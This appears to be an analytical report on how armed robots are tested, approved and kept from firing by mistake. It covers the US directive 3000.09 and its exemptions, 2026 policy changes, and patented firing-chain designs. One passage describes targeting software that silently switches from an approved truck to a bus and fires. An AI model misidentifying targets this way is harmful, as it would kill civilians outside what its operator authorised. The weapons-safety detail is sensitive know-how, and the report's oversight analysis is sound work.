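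Suppose a program that tracks ships passes its records from one watch to the next without separating its guesses from its observations. Its behaviour gradually changes while its version number stays the same, so nothing prompts anyone to repeat the tests. A frozen classifier has no such memory, but its robot may still receive a list of suspected vehicles from command software that does, and that list may present guesses as observations.

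Richard and colleagues think that nobody can support a broad claim such as "the system is safe", but that narrower claims remain possible if the methods for them mature. The system may be trustworthy in one limited role and setting. Testers may be able to recognise a bad plan from its steps even when the final answer looks right. Software can check an action with serious consequences against written rules before the system carries it out, as a runtime monitor does. Testers can also measure how much the results vary from one run to the next.

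These claims apply fairly well to armed robots. The limited role corresponds to the robot's operating envelope. Checking the steps as well as the result would expose a robot that holds its fire at a school bus only because its gun is still turning. Engineers already know how to enforce limits on place and time, so an armed robot is in some ways an easier case than a planning agent, which can do almost anything its tools allow.

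The study relies on public documents, so secret programmes may already have better methods. Richard and colleagues ran no tests of their own, but inferred the weaknesses from how agents work and from the assumptions behind testing methods. They also identified supervision by an operator as a problem but did not assess the methods for testing it.

The most useful proposal for robots is probably to give test evidence an expiry date and an owner. Approval of the tracked robot could lapse after six months, after any retraining of the classifier, or when the crew reports a kind of vehicle that was not in the tests. A named officer would then have to decide whether the old results still apply, and the gun would stay unpowered until the officer had decided.

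## Who must test and approve armed robots

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the rank of the people who decide whether a robot's test results are good enough. The rank depends on whether an operator or software selects the targets. The directive also defines the categories of weapon.

### One robot, two routes

Suppose a company offers the US Army two versions of the tracked robot, with the same gun, cameras and classifier. In the remote-controlled version, the classifier draws boxes around vehicles, and the operator steers, picks a target and fires. In the target-selecting version, software chooses military vehicles on the mapped road and fires at them, while an operator watches and can stop it.

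The remote-controlled version counts as semi-autonomous, because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense directive still applies, because it covers armed platforms that people operate remotely. The Army has to verify the robot's hardware and software, test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, train its operators and have lawyers review it. But the robot needs approval only through the ordinary process for buying weapons.

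The target-selecting version needs two further approvals, each from three senior officials. The Pentagon's head of policy, its head of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it before formal development, which starts after the early design work. The head of policy, the head of acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before fielding.

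At the first review, the officials judge the design and plans. They check that the robot will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intends, or will otherwise stop or ask the operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the Army has a plan for testing it. At the second review, they require results from tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review, and a way to notice when the robot's surroundings or data change.

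The directive makes the head of research responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but does not set a failure rate or any other threshold itself. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This is reasonable, since a weapon that never fired would be safe but useless. But it leaves the three officials to decide whether, for example, one wrongful engagement in 100,000 encounters is acceptable, and whether a few thousand trials and some analysis are enough to support that figure.

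### Exemptions and the waiver

Some weapons that select their own targets need no senior review. The table applies the directive to several versions of the robot.

| Version of the robot | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks every target | No | A person selects the target |
| The operator normally picks, but the robot also has a target-selecting mode | Yes | The rule covers weapons with both modes |
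| Software picks military vehicles on a road | Yes | No exemption applies |
| Under supervision, software shoots down drones in a mass attack on a staffed base | No | Exemption for local defence against urgent or massed attacks |
| Under supervision, software shoots at intruders on foot | Yes | The local-defence exemption covers equipment, not people |
| Under supervision, software shoots at equipment to protect another deployed robot | No | Exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles |
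| Software jams enemy drones without physical force | No | Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The directive exempts weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle only if they intercept urgent or massed attacks, but it sets no such condition for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The Army could call the tracked robot an escort for an uncrewed supply truck and argue that the robot may select enemy vehicles as targets without senior review. The directive also has no separate rule for targeting a vehicle with people inside, although a shot at the vehicle may well kill them.

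A programme that claims an exemption must record its reasons before development and again before fielding. If a military service asks, a working group of officials will advise on whether a weapon needs senior review. The directive does not require the three approving officials to check the exemption claim, so a programme with a doubtful case has some incentive not to ask for advice.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. On paper, the Army could then send the target-selecting robot to war without the three officials' approval, but it would still have to test the robot and have lawyers examine it. The directive doesn't specify how much testing would be enough in an emergency.

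### After a software change

After the robot's first operational tests, engineers have to test later software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive describes a robot's behaviour in terms of operating states. The tracked robot might have six: parked, driving, searching, armed, firing and waiting for a lost link. That gives 6 × 5 = 30 possible moves between states, and designers should block some of them, such as going straight from parked to firing. If an update adds a state, such as "link lost but still searching", testers have to examine the robot's behaviour in it. A change to the permitted moves may require new tests of the whole robot.

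This works well for the control logic but poorly for the classifier. Retraining could make the robot mistake water tankers for missile launchers without adding a state or changing a permitted move. Engineers would then have to rely on the general duty to check critical safety features, which helps only if they count target recognition as a critical safety feature.

The three officials must also review the robot again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. Adding more pictures of the same trucks in the same valley probably wouldn't count, but moving from the mapped road to a farming district probably would. Weekly retraining is harder to judge, because 50 trivial updates may add up to a substantial change. Under the directive, the comparison is with the version the officials approved,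 so someone has to keep checking the robot against that version.

The officials must also see proof that engineers can reprogram the robot quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A robot that engineers can correct in a day is safer than one they need a year to correct, but its software may change faster than anyone can test it.

### Legal reviews in Britain and Australia

For most countries, the legal review is a treaty obligation. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

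Article 36 lets each state choose its reviewers and does not require it to publish the result. Lawyers reviewing the remote-controlled version of the robot can assume that the operator will apply the law in each attack, as a soldier with a rifle does. For the version that selects targets, they need to know how often and where the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, because without those figures they would be relying only on a description of the weapon.

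In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out these reviews. In November 2024 the ministry published a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It requires each main branch of the ministry to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and the approval a project needs depends partly on its ethical risk.

The British directive applies to systems that use AI, whether or not they select targets. It would therefore cover the remote-controlled robot, because a classifier draws boxes on the operator's screen. That classifier does not trigger senior review in the United States. The British approach seems a better way to catch software that misleads an operator. The American rule is better at catching a gun that selects its own targets using simple handwritten rules, because it applies whether or not those rules count as AI.

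Australia has also published its procedure for Article 36 reviews, in a 2018 working paper for the UN weapons talks. A year later it described a wider "system of control" that includes design, testing, training, limits on use and an evaluation after the weapon has been used. The legal review is one check among several in this system, which suits a robot whose safety depends on where a commander sends it. But a published procedure doesn't show how strictly officials apply it, and neither country routinely publishes its reviews.

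### A revision due in September

The American directive was meant to change in 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the policy "absolutely needs updating". According to Military Times, he cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran. Senator Joni Ernst complained at the same hearing that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. The administration was seeking $55 billion for its autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million in the current year.

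In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new directive within 90 days, a deadline that expired on 3 September. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, verification and validation, and for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it doesn't explain how to tell which barriers are unnecessary. A separate clause gave defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems.

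No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so programmes presumably still follow the 2023 text when testing armed robots. But the Pentagon may have changed its policy without saying so. The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unannounced revision of US targeting doctrine that officials approved in April. According to the new doctrine, there will be systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also includes a warning to commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight.

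Outsiders have trouble following even the existing policy. A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the policy does not require this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, and the 2023 version requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgement by approving the tracked robot's road, hours and targets, without seeing any of the vehicles it shoots.

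According to Breaking Defense (2023), the 2023 revision explained how to conduct a review whose procedure had been unclear, and Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, called the changes "relatively minor". Nine months later, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Pentagon was not disclosing which weapons had been through the review. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the review has stopped dangerous weapons or delayed useful ones.

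Congress may put some of the rules into law. Arms Control Today reports that the defence bill a Senate committee approved in June would require the senior review by law and set criteria for testing. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might help testers more than another general principle. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. By mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had yet to negotiate and pass a final bill. A law would matter because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and the deputy secretary can already waive the review.

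### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. The office is independent of the programmes whose weapons it assesses. It approves the operational test plan for any autonomous weapon under its oversight and evaluates whether the tests were rigorous enough. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

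In May 2025, five months after the manual appeared, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today, although the Senate bill would make it responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work as expected.

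The military services also run their own tests, so the robot still gets tested if the office is smaller. But fewer independent people can ask whether the service used too few kinds of vehicle, or drove the same 60 vehicles past the camera repeatedly. Those questions take time and statistical skill, and the people running a programme that is behind schedule have little reason to raise them.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a related review on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials involved in ten AI projects, including weapons and tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the results:

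- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations.
- Four said the projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment.
- The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

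The GAO sampled only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if it had picked them at random, the share of all projects with no clear answer on monitoring could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules. A team that has identified risks may also be more careful than one that has found none, so the first result isn't necessarily bad.

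The answers on monitoring are harder to excuse because, if any of those three projects is an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, the directive already requires its owners to watch for changes that call for new tests. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the responsibilities of the office that oversees AI and address the understaffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

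### What Project Agincourt changes

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command for the military's drones and robots. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who previously led the development of uncrewed systems.

The project gives new organisations a large role in testing. According to the National Law Review, a small Pentagon office under West will handle technology development and developmental testing, in which engineers find and fix faults. A joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The services will still do most of the buying. The Senate bill would go further and give a new robotics command its own authority to conduct operational tests.

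The tracked robot's eventual users would therefore try it much earlier. This could expose problems with gloves, displays and stop buttons while they are still cheap to fix. But a task force that has to field robots quickly will also judge whether they are ready, which is a conflict of interest, and a smaller test office will have less capacity to check the task force's conclusions.

The order of testing and fielding may also change. West and Strasiser wrote in a 19 October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in quantity and which it drops. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* notes that the letter gives no start date for operational testing. Meanwhile, the Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

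Directive 3000.09 still applies. Its definition of fielding covers any operational use, including the use of prototypes, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. The Army could enter the target-selecting robot in a competition without the second approval, but it would need that approval, an exemption or a waiver to send the robot into combat, even to see how it performs. The published accounts of the project don't explain how its leaders will fit the reviews into their timetable.

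That timetable is short. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon planned to propose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the leaders may need that option.

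### The case for speed and the case for waiting

Hegseth argues for moving faster on the grounds that waiting also kills people. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report, he complains that war is changing faster than the process that supports it. The report attributes about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine to drones. If a gun that can shoot drones down takes six months to approve, the soldiers it would have protected are left exposed during that time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* also criticises the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology.

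Hegseth has already applied this reasoning to weapons that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises his memo of 28 September. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, and officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or limited approvals while the paperwork continues. Hegseth reissued the memo in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

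Much of this is sensible. A second team that repeats the same safety review of the same gun probably learns little, and an interim approval can limit a weapon to the conditions in which it has passed its tests. A ten-day limit is riskier, because lawyers who need another month of test results will be under pressure to call the information complete. Requiring an explanation only for refusals also makes it easier to approve a weapon than to refuse it.

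Opponents of faster fielding reply that it moves the risk from the test range to soldiers and civilians. The soldiers may know that their robot is new, but people driving along the road don't. Anthropic similarly argued in its dispute with the Pentagon that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

A rough calculation shows when each side is right. The number of lives lost to delay is the number of months of delay multiplied by the lives the robot would save each month. The number of lives saved by extra tests is, on average, the chance of a dangerous hidden fault, multiplied by the chance that the tests find it and by the number of people the fault would kill before anyone noticed. The figures below are invented.

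| | Gun that shoots down drones at a base | Robot that selects vehicles on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Extra testing time | 3 months | 3 months |
| Lives the robot would save each month | 4 | 0.1 |
| **Lives lost through delay** | **12** | **0.3** |
| Chance of a dangerous hidden fault | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the tests find it | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths before anyone notices it | 10 | 40 |
| **Lives saved by the tests** | **0.5** | **2** |

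With these numbers, the Army should hurry the anti-drone gun and hold back the road robot. Real planners don't know these figures, especially the chance of an undiscovered fault. The calculation also treats a soldier's life and a civilian's as interchangeable, which they are not under the laws of war. Still, it shows why a good argument for rushing out air defences does little to justify rushing out every armed robot.

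Those who favour speed also argue that combat is the best test. They are partly right, because an enemy will jam, deceive and attack a robot in ways that no test range can fully reproduce, as Anduril found in Ukraine. Combat quickly shows whether the radio works, the tracks hold and the battery lasts. It is much worse at revealing wrongful attacks, because a burning truck looks like a success on video regardless of who was in it. If planners choose between robots by counting destroyed vehicles, they may favour one that shoots too readily.

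Remote-controlled robots need no senior review. Running the target-selecting software in the background on these robots would give officials some evidence from combat before they decided whether to let the software shoot.

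## How a remote-controlled weapon is kept from firing by mistake

When an operator fires a remote-controlled weapon, the command passes from a switch, through a radio and a computer, to the gun's trigger. Any part of this firing chain can fail in a way that resembles a command to fire. The chain therefore includes barriers, which are devices or signals that must all be in the right state before the weapon can fire, so one false signal should not be enough to fire it.

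*Robot deployed weapon system and safing method* (Morin, Deguire and colleagues, 2011) describes such a chain for a small tracked robot with an M249 light machine gun. The company Foster-Miller filed the application in 2007, and it became US patent 7,974,736. According to the patent, the military had not yet deployed a robot of this kind, mainly because of safety concerns. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new but do not test how often the gun fires by mistake, so the patent does not show how well the design works.

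### From the key to the shot

The operator's control unit has two arming switches and a fire switch, which the operator must use in order.

| What the operator does | What the robot does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts a key, selects single shots or automatic fire, and turns the "Arm 1" switch | Its controller, a small computer, takes off the gun's mechanical safety and enables the firing circuit | The Arm 1 light comes on once the firing circuit has acknowledged the command |
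| Lifts a cover and flips the "Arm 2" switch | Its controller supplies power to the firing circuit | The Arm 2 light comes on |
| Lifts another cover and pushes the fire switch | The gun fires one shot or, in automatic mode, a burst of 2.2 seconds | The camera picture shows the result |

If the operator uses the switches in the wrong order, the controllers report an error and the firing circuit stays inactive. The weapon therefore doesn't fire if someone's knee bumps the fire switch on the way to the range. The lights are useful because they show what the robot has done, which may differ from the operator's command.

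At a typical 800 rounds a minute, a gun fires about 30 rounds in a 2.2-second burst. A design that prevents the first burst is therefore much more valuable than one that stops the gun quickly after a false command.

Rudakevych, Ciholas and Pack (2013) describe a different sequence in *Remote digital firing system*, iRobot's US patent 8,375,838. The operator's physical key carries a code that identifies the robot, and the robot validates the code before it arms its firing circuit. A single electrical pulse then starts a mechanism that takes off the gun's safety, waits a set time, pulls the trigger and puts the safety back on.

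The Foster-Miller gun's safety is off from Arm 1 until the operator or a fault disarms it, while the iRobot gun's safety is off only around the moment of the shot. But a stray pulse that reached the iRobot mechanism would both take off the safety and pull the trigger. The better choice depends on where stray signals are most likely, which the patents don't show.

### Two radio links and a regular message

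The Foster-Miller robot receives its driving, arming and firing commands over a main radio link with a line-of-sight range of up to 800 metres. The control unit has a stop switch that uses this link. The operator also has a handheld unit with its own power source and a kill switch. This unit communicates over a separate cut-off link with a relay on the robot that can disconnect the battery. The cut-off link has a longer range than the main link and uses a different protocol.

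A stop button's message may never reach the robot. Morin and colleagues therefore have the control unit and the handheld unit each send a periodic message that in effect permits the robot to continue, and the robot enters a safe state if either message stops arriving. If the message on the main link stops, the robot's controller puts the mechanical safety on and cuts power to the firing circuit. If the message on the cut-off link stops, the relay opens and cuts power to the whole robot.

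Designers have to decide how many messages in a row the robot can miss before it disarms. Suppose the control unit sends the message ten times a second and the radio loses one message in 100 at random. A robot that disarmed after one missing message would do so about every ten seconds, and soldiers would soon stop using it. If it waited for two missing messages in a row, it would disarm about every 17 minutes. If it waited for three, it would disarm about every 28 hours, and a real break in the radio link would still disarm the gun in about 0.3 seconds. Real radios lose messages in clusters, for instance when the robot passes behind a wall, so designers would have to measure the losses before choosing a number.

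When the main link recovers, the gun stays safe until the operator resets Arm 1. The simple five-input rule instead restored firing power as soon as the link returned.

Having two links, either of which can stop the robot, also makes it less available. If each link is down 1% of the time, and the outages are independent, the robot is out of action about 2% of the time. The added safety is usually worth the lost time on a training range, but soldiers who rely on the gun for protection may disagree.

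### What happens in four faults

If the fire switch sticks in the "on" position before the operator arms the gun, the firing circuit does not respond, because it has not received both arming signals in sequence. If the switch sticks after a deliberate shot, the gun should stop after that shot or burst, because the operator has to use the switch again to keep firing. A fault in the firing circuit itself could bypass this limit. The operator can then turn off an arming switch or press the stop or kill switch, but these might not free a trigger that has jammed mechanically.

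A crash of the robot's main controller is the worst of the four faults for this design, because that controller is supposed to detect a missing message and put the safety on, and the stop switch also depends on it. The relay on the cut-off link has its own controller, which still receives its periodic message and so leaves the power on. Somebody has to notice the crash and press the kill switch. Engineers often handle such crashes with a watchdog timer, a separate circuit that cuts the power or restarts a computer when the computer stops sending it a regular signal.

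If the robot drives out of range, the main link fails first because it has a shorter range than the cut-off link. The controller then puts the mechanical safety on and cuts power to the firing circuit, while the operator can still stop the robot with the kill switch. If the robot continues beyond the range of the cut-off link, the relay opens and the motors lose power. This order helps because the robot needs power to move the mechanical safety, and if the cut-off link failed first, the robot could lose power with the safety still off. Power loss alone may not hold a vehicle on a slope, so the patent also mentions a version that applies a parking brake.

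The main link can also fail at close range, for instance if the control unit's radio breaks when the robot is 50 metres away. The gun becomes safe in the same way, and the kill switch still works. But the operator can no longer drive the robot back, so someone may have to walk out to it.

If only the cut-off link fails, the relay in the typical version of the design cuts the robot's power, and the mechanical safety stays where it was. The gun can't fire electrically, but its safety may be off when a soldier arrives to recover it.

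### Unsafe until proven safe

An unlit arming light on the control unit of a Foster-Miller robot may mean that the gun is safe, or only that the robot has no power and can't transmit the position of its safety. The Department of Defense's 2021 guide advises crews to consider a robot unsafe until they can verify that it is in a safe state, especially if it has been out of sight or out of contact.

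The guide asks designers to provide a way to confirm that the weapons are safe when the robot returns, and suggests doing this visually. A mark on the mechanical safety that a soldier can read from behind the gun might be more useful than another light on the control unit. Rudakevych and colleagues describe safety and trigger mechanisms that may default to safe after a power failure, a short circuit or an emergency stop. The crew should still check the safety by eye, because mud or a bent part could stop the mechanism from moving.

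The guide also advises loading and energising weapons as late as possible. A short circuit cannot fire an electrically triggered gun that has no power. If the firing circuit has power for only ten minutes of a six-hour mission, a stray signal can fire the gun during only one thirty-sixth of the mission. Energising the gun late also protects the loading crew, who are closest to it at the start.

Loading the gun late is harder than supplying firing power late, because nobody is on board to load it. The 2007 edition notes another difficulty: some users want their weapons ready for combat as soon as possible. The Arm 2 switch is a reasonable compromise, since the gun can leave the base loaded and get firing power only when the operator expects to shoot.

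The guide is weaker than one might expect on stopping a robot. It says the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible", whereas in the 2018 version that Demmick and Fornoff presented, the operator "must have the ability" to do so. The softer wording is realistic, since a command can't get through a broken link or stop a bullet already fired, but it also gives a programme an excuse to leave the function out. Under a separate, firmer precept for designers, the robot should have an abort function that puts it into a safe state. Designers can make an abort almost always possible by using a periodic message, because the gun then stops even if the link breaks.

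The guide says the abort command may need its own path, so that a fault that disables normal control does not also disable the abort. It also says the abort function should be separate from any AI software. For tests and training, it advises designers to consider giving several people the ability to stop the gun.

Stopping the robot is useful only if its safe state is actually safe. In one of the guide's examples, a steering cable snapped on an uncrewed boat, and the boat entered its preset safe state, which was to spin until it ran out of fuel.

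### Why a fourth barrier may add almost nothing

Suppose a gun has three barriers, and each fails in one mission in 1,000. Failure here means that the barrier lets a signal through when it should block it. If the failures are independent, all three barriers fail together in one mission in a billion:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

Now suppose that 1% of each barrier's failures have a cause that defeats all the barriers at once, such as a voltage surge. Let *p* be the chance that one barrier fails, *s* the share of failures with a common cause, and *n* the number of barriers. Then

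chance that all fail ≈ *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)^*n*

With three barriers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.00099³, or about one in 100,000. The small shared part makes this 10,000 times more likely. The 1% is an illustration, and the guide gives no measured share.

| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if 1% of failures are shared |
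|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in 1,000 | one in 1,000 |
| 2 | one in a million | about one in 91,000 |
| 3 | one in a billion | about one in 100,000 |
| 4 | one in a trillion | about one in 100,000 |

When barriers can fail from a shared cause, the second barrier greatly reduces the risk, the third reduces it by about 9%, and the fourth by about 0.01%. Halving the shared failures would halve the risk. An engineer who can make only one improvement should therefore separate the existing barriers instead of adding another of the same kind. A barrier that doesn't share the common cause is much more valuable. For example, a mechanical block that depends on neither the electronics nor the radio, and that also fails once in 1,000 missions, would reduce the risk to one in 100 million.

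With three barriers and 1% of failures shared between them, the tracked robot would fire unintentionally about once in 100,000 missions, ten times its limit of one in a million. Designers could meet the limit by reducing the shared fraction to below about 0.1%. Late energising might also be enough. If shared failures are brief and random, powering the firing circuit for only ten minutes in six hours cuts the rate to about one in 3.6 million. Late energising would not help much against a lasting failure, such as switches welded shut, because the gun would fire as soon as the power came on.

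In the Foster-Miller design, the signals from Arm 1, Arm 2 and the fire switch all pass through the same controller in the control unit, the same radio link and the same controller on the robot, so they are not three independent barriers. If a software error made the robot's controller act as though all three messages had arrived, it could take off the safety, power the firing circuit and shoot. The cut-off link is much more independent, but its relay has to supply power during a mission so that the robot can move. The kill switch is therefore more likely to stop a second burst than to prevent the first.

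Shared software is probably the hardest problem to see from outside, because two separately wired boxes can contain the same mistake. The guide cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which failed because software from the Ariane 4 could not fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. The guide also describes a research aircraft whose flight-control computer crashed while the aircraft was on the ground, because less important code had overwritten safety data in the computer's memory.

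A shared power supply can damage several electronic switches at once, and some switches fail in the "on" position. Losing a shared radio is usually less dangerous, because all the permissions disappear together. The danger with a shared radio is a false or late permission, such as a fire command that arrives after the target has gone. The guide therefore suggests limiting how long safety-related commands stay valid.

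The operator can also be a shared cause of failure. Someone who wrongly believes that the robot is in training mode will turn the key, flip Arm 2 and press the fire switch in the correct order. A clear display of the robot's mode might help prevent this mistake, as might requiring a second person to agree before the weapon fires, but separate wiring doesn't help.

Designers can make some shared faults easier to detect. *Method and system for operating a safety-critical device via a non-secure network* (2023), US patent application 2023/0229794, describes a switch that sends opposite signals on two channels. "Enabled" is high on one and low on the other, and "disabled" is the reverse. If a fault makes both signals high or both low, they match neither setting.

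The applicants also state that dangerous failures are rarer than SIL 4 requires. SIL 4 is the strictest level in the international standard for electronic safety systems, and for continuous use it requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To show this by trials alone, one device would have to run for about 34,000 years without such a failure. Realistically, the figure can only come from analysis, and it would depend heavily on what the analysts assumed about failures with a shared cause.

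### A person arms the gun and software fires it

US patent 11,946,710, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), combines a person's permission with machine-learned target detection. The patent website Justia lists it under the Norwegian company Kongsberg Defence & Aerospace. The design builds on the switch with opposite signals.

The company's starting point is that live video needs a high-bandwidth radio, which has a relatively short range. If software on the robot finds and tracks the target, the operator can make a decision from still images and a map, and these can travel over a slower radio with better coverage. The gun fires only when its fire-control system has three signals:

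- an activation signal, with which the operator hands control of the gun to the targeting software
- an arming signal, which the operator sends with a physical switch over a separate hardware path
- a trigger signal from the targeting software

Neural networks search the area for threats. Once the software locks onto one, it sends the operator images, the target's position and type, and the positions of friendly forces. The operator can then arm a particular weapon.

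Before sending the trigger signal, the software checks that it has kept a high-confidence lock on the target since it requested permission, that the permission came within the time limit, and that the system has remained stable. If the lock has broken or the time has run out, the software should withhold the trigger signal. The permission then lapses, although the arming signal may still be present. The arming signal stops when its link develops a severe fault or the operator turns off the switch.

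The separate hardware path is a good defence against inadvertent firing. If the neural network mistakes a shadow for a tank while the operator is looking elsewhere, the gun has no arming signal and cannot fire. Kongsberg considered dividing the safety steps among programs on the targeting computer, or attaching a separate safety card to it, but rejected both because the decision would still have depended on a single point. The fire-control software also stays the same, because it treats the targeting software as another operator. Engineers therefore do not have to verify all of it again.

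The patent's claim that no error will cause unintended firing is too strong. Its reasoning, that other units would also have to fail, is fair until the operator gives permission. After that, the activation and arming signals are already present, and only the targeting software controls whether and when the weapon fires. Both signals also pass through the same control unit on the robot, so they are not fully independent. Operators could reduce the risk by turning off the arming switch after every engagement.

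The hardware can't detect whether the gun is pointing at the target the operator approved. Suppose the operator approves a military truck as the target, the truck passes behind a bus, and the software starts following the bus without registering a break in the track. The software's confidence is high, the time limit has not passed and the arming signal is on, so the gun fires at the bus. The patent proposes a stricter confidence threshold while the software waits for permission, and possibly limits on where the target may be. Both should help, but they still rely on the targeting software to detect its own mistake.

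It is unclear whether Kongsberg's design complies with the Department of Defense's guide. Under the guide, a weapon should fire only after at least two independent messages, and "both messages should not originate within" the robot. In Kongsberg's design, a person sends the arming message and the robot sends the trigger. That is acceptable if the guide means that at least one message must come from outside the robot, but not if both must. The guide also says that AI should not control the functions for engaging and firing, yet elsewhere it allows software to consent to a shot under criteria that the operator has set. The drafters could usefully clarify the guide, because a reviewer could now use it to justify either accepting or rejecting the design.

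Avoiding a wrong target depends mostly on the operator's judgement, because no barrier will stop the shot if the operator approves a water tanker mislabelled as a target. The time limit on permission to fire prevents the robot from acting on an old permission, but it may also make such a mistake more likely by hurrying the operator who has to check the picture.

Kongsberg also intends the design for a mode in which the operator approves a class of objects in a defined area beforehand and then supervises. Under the US directive, a robot in this mode would be an autonomous weapon system. The three signals would still help keep the gun from firing beyond what the operator had approved, but nobody would have to look at each vehicle before the robot fired.

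## Delay, jamming and lost links in remote control

The barriers in a firing chain keep a remote-controlled gun from shooting when nobody has decided to shoot. They don't help when the operator is watching outdated video or when commands have stopped reaching the robot. Distance, buildings and faulty equipment can cause these problems, and in a war the enemy will try to cause them too.

### From the camera to the gun

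When something appears in front of the tracked robot, the operator's response passes through several stages. The times in the table are illustrative. The last column shows how far the robot travels during each stage at 5 metres per second.

| Stage | Delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The camera records a picture | 30 ms | 0.15 m |
| A computer on the robot compresses it | 80 ms | 0.40 m |
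| The radio sends it | 50 ms | 0.25 m |
| The control station decompresses and displays it | 90 ms | 0.45 m |
| The operator notices the problem and moves a hand | 500 ms | 2.50 m |
| The control station sends the command | 100 ms | 0.50 m |
| The brake, motor or trigger responds | 150 ms | 0.75 m |
| **Total** | **1,000 ms** | **5.00 m** |

The first four stages make up the video delay, here 250 milliseconds. US Army engineers at Picatinny Arsenal set this maximum as a design goal, according to Army News Service's *Remote lethality* (2014), but the article doesn't report what delay they achieved.

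With a video delay of 250 milliseconds, a robot driving at 5 metres per second is 1.25 metres further along the road than its picture shows. If its gun mount is turning at 30 degrees per second, the gun points 7.5 degrees past the direction on the screen, which is about 13 metres to one side at a range of 100 metres. Turning the mount at 2 degrees per second reduces the error to half a degree, or about 90 centimetres at the same range, but gives the target more time to move away.

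Remote control adds only 350 of the 1,000 milliseconds, because a driver on board would have the same reaction time and the same brakes. The added delay makes little difference on an empty road but matters more for a gun that fires ten rounds a second. If a child runs into the line of fire, the gun fires about ten more rounds before the operator can stop it, three or four of them because of the remote link.

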